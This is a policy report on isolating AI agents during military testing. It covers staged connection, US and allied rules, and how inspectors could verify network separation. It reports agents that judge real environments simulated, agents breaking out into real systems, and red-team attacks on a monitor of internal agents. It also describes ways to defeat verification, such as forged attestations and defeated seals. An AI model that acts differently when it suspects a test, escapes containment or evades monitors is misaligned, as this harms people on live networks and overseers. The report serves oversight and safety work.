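An agent with an open connection may not believe that its environment is real. During the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 had real internet access and still concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Opening the boundary to make a test more convincing could therefore lead an agent to act on real systems while believing that its actions have no consequences. Li and colleagues warn that this belief may lead models to behave badly in a simulation.

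It would be safer to keep the boundary closed and measure whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Evaluators could give the agent similar tasks in an ordinary test and in shadow testing, then compare how often it skips a required check. They could also use Li and colleagues' software, which is public and works with AISI's Inspect, to ask the model which transcripts look like tests. If the model can't tell them apart, it is less likely to have done well because it recognized the test. But evaluators would have to repeat the comparison with every new model.

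### Connecting an agent in stages

An armed force can connect an agent in stages between a sealed laboratory and full access to the live network, and require evidence before each stage.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented data and stand-in weapons | The agent completes its tasks, stops when a task is impossible and cannot get out during supervised escape attempts |
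| Recorded data | A fixed copy of past reports | Results hold up on recordings the developers have never seen, including faulty ones |
| Live data in | A one-way feed, with outputs going only to evaluators | Results remain good for weeks, and the agent behaves much as it did in earlier stages |
| Limited outputs | A few trained users and a few actions that staff can undo | Users catch deliberately planted errors, and staff have reversed changes and rehearsed a shutdown |
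| Full use | The tools that commanders have approved | Monitoring continues, and any important change sends the agent back to an earlier stage |

Some military work already resembles the middle stages. In April 2026, the US Army's I Corps used live data to simulate a long-distance battle across the South China Sea, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army highlights AI-enabled command and control as key to multi-domain operations* (2026). Scarlet Dragon's staff also compared several routes for commercial data before they would "turn the spigot on full blast", as one of them told Breaking Defense.

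The live-data stage could take months. Under the 3/*n* rule, evaluators would need about 3,000 proposals with no dangerous errors to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. At 50 proposals a day, that would take 60 days, or longer if many proposals concern the same few targets. Evaluators also need a way to judge whether each proposal was wrong, which shadow testing often does not provide.

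Isolation ends when the agent's output first reaches a live system. From then on, the armed force is using the agent, even if evaluators are still collecting results, so someone with authority over that system has to accept the risk. A sensible first output might be a suggested maintenance date for a truck, stored in a separate table that staff can delete. Orders to weapons should come last, if at all, because a launch can't be undone.

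If evaluators have removed an agent's safeguards, it should never leave the first stage, because connecting it to a live network would add a great deal of danger and provide very little information.

Updates are the biggest practical problem. If a supplier replaces the model every two months, a 60-day shadow test will finish just as its results become outdated. The armed force can keep using the older model, accept weaker evidence for the new one or repeat only some of the tests. Repeating only some tests may be reasonable after a small change to the agent's software, but it is hard to justify for a new model, which may recognise tests or look for ways around limits more often than its predecessor.

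### Where supporters and critics still differ

Supporters and critics of connected tests can agree on using live data and real users. They disagree mainly about when an agent's outputs should reach live systems. Supporters can point out that some faults appear only when outputs reach those systems. For example, a live database might cut off the end of a long target description, or an officer might ignore a useful warning because 30 others arrived that morning. Critics can reply that an up-to-date copy of the database would reveal the first fault and another team of officers would reveal the second. That is often true, but copies fall out of date, and few headquarters have a spare team.

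Delay is also risky, because an army that waits for a better test may send troops into battle with slower planning and worse information. This argument is stronger for Transportation Command in the middle of a war than for a peacetime exercise that staff could repeat a few months later, and stronger for software that schedules cargo than for software that proposes strikes.

CNAS suggests that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew. This makes sense for a small drone over an empty range. An agent on a command network has no crew either, but it could endanger people hundreds of kilometres away who do not know about the test.

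Supporters regard equipment left behind after an exercise as a success because troops can use it immediately. The defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that generative AI tools from the experiments also support commands between events, so operators can keep refining how they use them. Critics could fairly ask when the experiment ends, because if an agent goes from an exercise into daily work without a separate decision, nobody has to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

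Exercise organisers could settle part of the dispute by recording, for each fault, whether exposing it required live data, real users or an output that reached a live system. If very few faults required an output to reach a live system, the case for running early tests on connected systems would be weak. The public accounts of Scarlet Dragon and the Global Information Dominance Experiments do not include this information.

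## What do laws and military rules require?

An armed force in a hurry will be tempted to skip the early stages of connecting an agent unless a rule prevents it. US law defines an isolated environment for military AI, but no public statute or Pentagon rule appears to require the armed forces to test an agent in one before connecting it to a live system. The closest requirement is a general cyber security control, which officials can set aside. The other rules mostly concern whether a test is realistic, whether its data are sound and who approves the result.

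### The sandbox provision

The main US statute is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for the 2026 financial year, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1534 defines an AI sandbox as a "secure, isolated computing environment" where people can experiment with AI, test it and learn to use it "without affecting operational systems". The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025).

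The section gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer until 1 April 2026 to set up a task force on these sandboxes. The task force must identify the requirements that the department's sandboxes share, list existing solutions and match them to those requirements. It must also write guidance for users and, where possible, speed up "authority to operate" approvals. An authority to operate is a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and to accept the remaining risk.

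None of these duties requires anyone to use a sandbox. A commander could connect an untested agent to a live target database without violating section 1534.

The definition would also make a weak safety standard. It rules out effects on operational systems but does not mention secrets leaking into the sandbox. It leaves "isolated" undefined, so a software container on a shared server might qualify. The definition also requires the sandbox to be usable without specialist knowledge. That suits an office worker learning to build an agent, but a range for testing hacking agents needs specialists to run it, so it may not fit the definition.

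*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, praises Congress for giving staff a place to try AI and fail. It recommends that the task force plan how successful experiments will move from the sandbox into operations, a step the section hardly addresses. Such a plan would be a good place to require a clean installation of any agent that passes its tests.

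### Security standards and assessments

Section 1512 of the same act required a department-wide policy on AI cyber security within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, says the policy must cover threats such as data leakage, model tampering and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

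Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, which the Pentagon must then apply to its contractors. It could be the most useful of these provisions for isolation, since a contractor's environment was the weak point in several of the 2026 incidents. But the concerns that Basumallik and colleagues list from the section are all threats to AI systems: insider threats, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries. The Pentagon could choose to make the framework also cover containment failures, where the AI system is itself the source of danger.

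*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) created a team to develop a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The law requires testing procedures and security requirements, which the Pentagon must use to assess every "major" AI system. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. The definition excludes systems used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and not yet deployed for operational use.

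This compulsory assessment therefore does not apply to an agent until it enters live use, and it would not apply to a targeting agent with 40 users even then. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar criticism, noting that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

The timetable is slow as well. The framework is due on 1 June 2027 and the assessments on 1 January 2028. A supplier that releases a new model every two months would release about 12 between the signing of the act and the second deadline.

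Public records mostly don't show whether the Pentagon met the 2026 deadlines. It does not appear to have publicly announced that the sandbox task force exists. Basumallik and colleagues also found no public record by 30 June of whether it had set up a separate steering committee on advanced AI, which was due on 1 April. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the act generally requires them to brief congressional committees, not the public. The sandbox briefing was due on 1 August.

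### The Pentagon's test rules

DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational tests of AI, is binding inside the Department of Defense but excludes generative AI. It contains little about where a test should run. Planners must define the test infrastructure "with consideration for test range plans and safety" and combine live equipment with simulations to explore failures safely. A trained model may run in a simulated environment, on the planned operational hardware or in "another operational environment", so the manual does not rule out live systems.

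The manual is much stricter about keeping test data away from developers and has no comparable rule for networks. One provision could create a new network connection, since it tells testers to seek contracts that give them access to the developer's computing environment. Testers have good reason to want this access, because they need to check the developer's results, but somebody would have to control the connection.

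Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires realistic tests, new tests after changes, and designs that reduce the chance of unintended attacks. Basumallik and colleagues explain that senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

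The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so an agent that breaks into networks is exempt, and one that only recommends targets probably is too. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring many more agents under the directive.

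On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also provided for a classified annex, so stricter rules on test environments may exist in secret.

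The strongest statutory duty to test requires realistic testing. Under title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons programme cannot move beyond low-rate production until it has completed an initial operational test, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count. This rule does not protect the live systems around the test, and it does not cover most software agents because they are not major weapons programmes.

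The cyber security control mentioned above is NIST's control on separate test environments, which applies to changes an organisation plans to make to a live system. NIST includes it in the baseline for systems where a failure would do the most damage. The Pentagon's security rules draw on NIST's catalogue of controls, so an official who authorises a platform like Maven could insist that a new agent go through a separate test environment first. That official could also drop the control after recording a justification. NIST wrote the control with ordinary software changes in mind, such as an update that might introduce a security flaw.

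### The January 2026 memorandum

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, by contrast, calls for faster deployment. Courtney quotes its main instructions. The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes "a primary procurement criterion". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive non-statutory requirements. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed, which gives organisers a reason to include agents even if no suitable test environment is ready.

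The board's power matters because nearly all the rules that could require isolation are non-statutory. On a plain reading, the board could waive the test manual, a NIST control or an isolation rule that the Army wrote for itself. It could not waive section 1534, but that section does not require isolated tests. No public record shows that the board has waived an isolation requirement.

Thirty days is very short by the Pentagon's standards. According to Courtney, the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to authorise software for its networks. A two-month shadow test would not fit into thirty days either, even if staff started it on the day the model came out.

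The memorandum's case for speed is that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment roughly means that an AI system does what its users intend. Delay can lead to deaths in wartime, and the newest model may also be safer, as Claude Mythos 5.1 was in one of Anthropic's sandbox tests.

Some of the delay seems wasteful. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified an AI system for monitoring aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Ending this duplication would save months without opening any path to a live system.

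Courtney supports faster adoption but criticises the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused delay. He proposes a permanent certification route with tiers. An agent that drafts reports might need only a light check, while the tier for targeting agents could include a compulsory test in an isolated environment.

Basumallik and colleagues are more worried about the memorandum's priorities. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks. They think the memorandum indicates how the Pentagon will weigh the two, and they advise Congress to be "dogged" in checking that officials do the analysis properly.

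The memorandum's claim about risk is also too general to determine how a particular agent should be tested. Connecting an untested agent to a missile launcher could be reckless even though slow adoption of AI might well be the greater danger for the armed forces as a whole. Isolation need not take long either, since officials approved NORAD's separate test facility in less than two months. With a permanent facility for agents, evaluators could start testing a model the day it is released.

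The Pentagon has moved more of its experiments into operations. In May 2026, its AI office started a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in operational units to build AI into "live mission workflows", according to ExecutiveGov. The pilot's stated purpose is to integrate AI into military operations more quickly, though the teams could still begin in a sandbox.

### Classified networks and a smaller test office

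The May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for cloud systems that hold classified information. The War Department's announcement describes the purpose as "lawful operational use", which limits what the military may do with the models but doesn't specify where they should be tested first. The department has published only a summary of the contracts, so they may contain terms on testing that are not public.

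According to the announcement, more than 1.3 million people had used the department's general AI platform in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Most of these agents presumably do office work. There are too many to give each its own test range, so a workable isolation rule would have to depend on what an agent can reach and change.

The Pentagon has also cut staff at the office best placed to check such a rule. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by statute, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

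The Army, Navy and Air Force's own test organisations carry out the actual tests, which supporters of the cuts can cite in their favour. But those organisations belong to the services that want the equipment, and Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide an independent view. The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and any departures from the AI test manual. With half the staff and no contractors, it will find it harder to send someone to check a test site for stray cables connecting it to other systems.

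The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office further, reducing its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished on 10 June 2026, would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". It would require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets.

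The most useful part for isolation is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If officials recorded containment failures there, evaluators could learn from tests that went wrong but hurt no one. But the repository depends on units reporting their own mistakes, which they may not want to do.

The House version would close a gap in Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems for target development. The guidelines would cover a targeting agent even if it could not fire anything.

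A text from the House Armed Services Committee also proposed new regional test hubs and a central list of test facilities. The hubs could make isolated testing cheaper by letting several programmes share one site, but they would still need strong barriers between programmes.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the proposals in Congress leave important gaps in civilian protection. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress called for "robust guardrails" in the final act. As these accounts describe them, neither the House nor the Senate provisions require testing agents away from live systems.

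The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That text appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. It keeps the regional hubs in section 217, covers an alternative route for testing selected programmes in section 218, and sets up a pilot on automated data security for AI systems in section 234.

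### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is binding within the ministry but is not legislation. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess risks and plan their testing from an early stage. The most serious ethical risks go to the top of the ministry for a decision. JSP 936 assigns responsibility more clearly than section 1534 does, but it does not appear to contain a general rule that agents must be tested in an isolated environment before they are connected.

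In 2021, the NATO allies adopted six principles for responsible AI, which call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Their revised 2024 strategy added plans for shared testing arrangements. These are political commitments, and each country decides how to carry them out.

NATO's practice is more concrete than its principles. The United States and its allies run trials on a shared network, the Combined Federated Battle Laboratories Network, which they keep separate from their operational networks. It would be a natural place to test AI agents. But NATO also acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, only six months after setting out the requirement, so it now has a live targeting platform to which members might want to connect agents.

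In June 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported the best-known Chinese example of isolation, an "AI commander" that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built for large computer war games. It had full authority over the simulated forces and made decisions without human help. According to the newspaper, the system was confined to the laboratory because the Communist Party insists on its own command of the armed forces.

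This is a strong political reason for isolation, because a party that guards its command so closely is unlikely to hand it to an AI model. But the report was based on a journal article about a single research project, and it did not describe the laboratory's network connections. A ban on letting an AI system command real troops also would not necessarily stop engineers from testing a targeting agent on live data. China has published no detailed rules that would settle whether military test environments must be isolated.

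### International commitments

International declarations on military AI call for good testing but do not call on states to isolate the tests. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United States and Britain but not China. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout a system's life and for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves.

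The REAIM summits, a separate series, have produced similar language. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document that covered robust testing, but the United States and China did not.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Britain and China are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers need evidence of how a weapon behaves, so a state has a legal reason to test an agent that controls one. But the article concerns the lawful use of the weapon, so a state could comply with it while testing on a live network.

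| Rule | Legal force | Content on isolation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1534 | US statute | Defines an isolated sandbox but creates no duty to use it | Congress, through a briefing |
| Section 1533 | US statute | Requires testing procedures, but the compulsory assessments exclude systems used only for testing | A Pentagon team, which Congress can question |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | US statute | Require security policy and standards, which could include isolation | The Pentagon, with some reporting to Congress |
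| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding inside the Pentagon, with exceptions | Covers range safety and withheld test data, but not generative AI | DOT&E, for programmes on its list |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon, with waivers | Requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, with no general rule on separate networks | Senior officials, who report waivers to Congress |
| NIST control on test environments | Security standard that officials can adapt | Calls for a separate environment when analysing changes to high-impact systems | The official who authorises the system |
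| January 2026 memorandum | Order from the defence secretary | No known isolation rule, and a board can waive non-statutory ones | The Barrier Removal Board |
| JSP 936 | Binding inside Britain's Ministry of Defence | Requires planned testing, apparently without a general isolation rule | Senior officers for responsible AI |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Call for testing throughout a system's life | Each member state |
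| Chinese practice | No detailed public rule | One research system reportedly confined to a laboratory | Unknown |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Calls for rigorous testing but not isolation | Each state that endorses it |
| Article 36 | Treaty, binding on its parties | Requires a legal review of new weapons but not isolation | Each state that is a party |

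## Could an outside inspector or another state confirm the separation?

Almost every rule on testing military AI relies on officials inside the armed force to check compliance. An outside inspector would be more credible, but to confirm that no path connects the test environment to the live network, they would want a list of every machine and connection, the firewalls' rules, and the accounts that work on both. Anyone who stole this information would know where to attack the live network.

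Confirming the separation is in one respect easier than most AI reviews, because the claim being checked is more precise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are far too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. By contrast, an inspector could disprove the claim "No route leads from this server to that database" by finding a single cable that connects them. How much evidence an inspector can see depends on whether the inspector is a government official with a security clearance, an independent reviewer or a rival state.

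### Officials with clearances

National overseers can in principle see everything. GAO's auditors investigated NORAD's warning system and published their findings. The US military also inspects its own units' networks under its Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment programme, and the inspection teams could examine AI test environments too.

A security clearance is often not enough to give an inspector access, because secret programmes keep their own lists of people who may know about them. US law also lets the defence secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, although the secretary must explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general also risk dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

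### What OpenAI let its investigators see

Independent reviewers have less legal power than national overseers, so their access depends on what they can negotiate. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

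OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review. It could redact anything that was not public, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A military reviewer who needed an invitation for the next inspection would be under the same pressure.

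On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for sufficiently serious incidents.

### How withheld material changed a review

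Anthropic's reviewers have worked under several sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

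The public version left out some examples that were in the internal one, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone judging a military test environment from an unclassified summary could be misled in the same way, because an armed force would withhold far more.

METR had much more access for a second review, which examined whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. It received extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any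 findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This rule would suit a military inspection because the public could learn that secret evidence had affected the verdict without learning what the evidence was.

The terms have since become more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

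METR is also investigating the four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. Their agreement, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend, lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, but preparing for the review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident.

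Reviewers can also test a system instead of just reading about it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A similar team could try to get from a military test environment into a stand-in for the live network. It could then publish how many attempts succeeded, without revealing the network's layout.

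### Who pays and guards the reviewer?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Government funding would not make an armed force's reviewer independent if the money came from the defence ministry. A reviewer whom the legislature appointed and paid would be more independent.

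Reviewers also become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But a reviewer who took home a map of a command network would be a much more attractive target, so the map should stay on site.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the reviewers. Cotra wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous review from an overly friendly one, but armed forces mostly cannot allow this. A second security-cleared team could repeat part of the inspection without seeing the first team's conclusions, which would at least show whether the two teams disagreed.

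### What rival states could learn from a visit

A state cannot give a rival's inspectors the same access as its own employees, because the inspectors may also be spies. Ben Harack and colleagues argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that reaching an agreement on AI may depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to work out the technical details of verification for military AI. It proposed mechanisms for inspections and for continuous checks between them. Continuous checks are particularly important for isolation, because someone can reconnect a network minutes after the inspectors leave.

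Managed access, a method used in arms control, lets inspectors into a sensitive site while the host hides whatever is irrelevant to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a short-notice "challenge inspection" can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant may still find what they need in pipes and samples, but inspectors of an AI test environment would need to examine the computers and their connections.

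The timetable is also too slow. The host can have 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and up to another 108 hours before they get access to the site, or five days in total. A technician could easily unplug a cable in that time, whereas a factory might not be able to remove every trace of a banned chemical. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

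### Getting a yes-or-no answer

An information barrier lets inspectors check a secret object without learning the secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a device for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Detectors measured the radiation from a closed container, and a computer checked, for example, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. The inspectors saw only a green or red light, because the full measurements could have revealed the weapon's design.

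A network version might work like this:

1. The host gives each network device's settings a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and hands the list of hashes to the inspectors. The host adds a secret random number to each set of settings first, so that the inspectors can't work them out by guessing.
2. The host loads the settings into a sealed computer, which confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The computer searches for any chain of connections from the test to a live system and shows a green light if it finds none.
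4. The inspectors choose some of the devices at random. The sealed computer reads their settings directly and checks them against the hashes.

Both sides have to trust the computer. The host worries that it will leak data, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light. The two sides could build several identical computers and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

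Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating, but they can easily miss a single false entry, which is enough to hide a path. Suppose the host has declared 200 devices and the inspectors check 20. They have a 66% chance of finding at least one false entry if there are ten, but only a 10% chance if there is one. To be sure of finding it, they would have to check all 200, and even then they could miss a device that the host had left off the list.

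### Seals and chips that report on themselves

Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on cabinets and unused network sockets. A seal should show if someone has reconnected a cable, though it can't stop them from doing so. Some electronic seals also record when it happened. But in a 1997 study, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat all 94 types of seal they examined.

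Hardware attestation could check the software between visits. As a computer starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it. A security chip combines these hashes in sequence:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

H is a function whose output changes completely if any input changes. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip uses a secret key to sign that number together with the final value. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer. If the final value matches the approved one, the computer started with the approved software.

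The signature doesn't prove that nobody has plugged in another cable. Sending it to an inspector abroad also requires a connection out of the test environment, though a one-way link could be enough if someone typed in the random number by hand.

The host also possesses the computer, so it can attack the chip. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. Anyone with such a key can forge the chip's attestations. A government with a laboratory and plenty of time could probably do more.

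| Tool | If someone reconnects the network | If a second environment exists |
|---|---|---|
| Managed-access visit | Finds the connection only if it is still there during the visit | No help unless inspectors can demand access to undeclared sites |
| Information barrier | The green light is out of date as soon as the settings change | The computer analyses only the devices it is given |
| Seals | May reveal the change at the next visit, unless the new connection avoids the sealed parts | No help |
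| Hardware attestation | Can detect changed software but usually not a new cable | No help, because undeclared machines don't report |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | May reveal a connection that staff use regularly | The best chance of finding it, but no guarantee |

### The undeclared environment

Ruling out a second, hidden environment is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. But the study covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A military agent could run in one room, on a few servers that satellites would not detect.

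For years, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme inside supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts who visited some of the institutes in 1991 still could not get their hosts to admit what the work was for.

No current tool would let a rival confirm that all of a state's military AI tests are isolated. At best, inspectors could confirm that one declared environment was isolated when they visited, and that nobody had visibly disturbed it since.

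Difficulty confirming the separation may be less of a problem than difficulty confirming a limit on missiles. A state may gain an advantage by secretly building extra missiles, but it mostly endangers itself by letting its test agents reach its own launchers. It therefore has good reasons to isolate its tests even if nobody checks. A rival most urgently needs a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

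### Advance notice and hotlines

States can give notice of tests without letting anyone inspect them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile and to give the launch and impact areas. A similar agreement for AI could cover tests in which an agent controls real weapons or radars, or attacks networks at a large test range. The notice could give the dates, the general location and a contact, without describing the agent.

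Such a notice would give a rival another possible explanation for a strange radar signal or an attempted break-in, though it would not prove that the test was isolated. The rival would also learn when to watch, so states might refuse to announce their most sensitive tests, which could be the most dangerous ones.

After an AI test accident, a state would need to send a message quickly. The message might include the time of the accident, the network addresses the agent had used and confirmation that staff had stopped the agent. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms control notices around the clock, for messages about serious cyber incidents too. They could use the same centers to report AI test accidents.

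States do not always use the communication channels they have. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of certain warning-system incidents that could risk nuclear war, yet Brezhnev apparently learned of the 1979 false alarm from the press. India accidentally launched a missile in 2022 and publicly acknowledged it two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

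A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as a test accident. An honest explanation would be easier to believe if the government had announced the test beforehand. So would one with details the other side could check, such as whether the attack stopped at the stated time.
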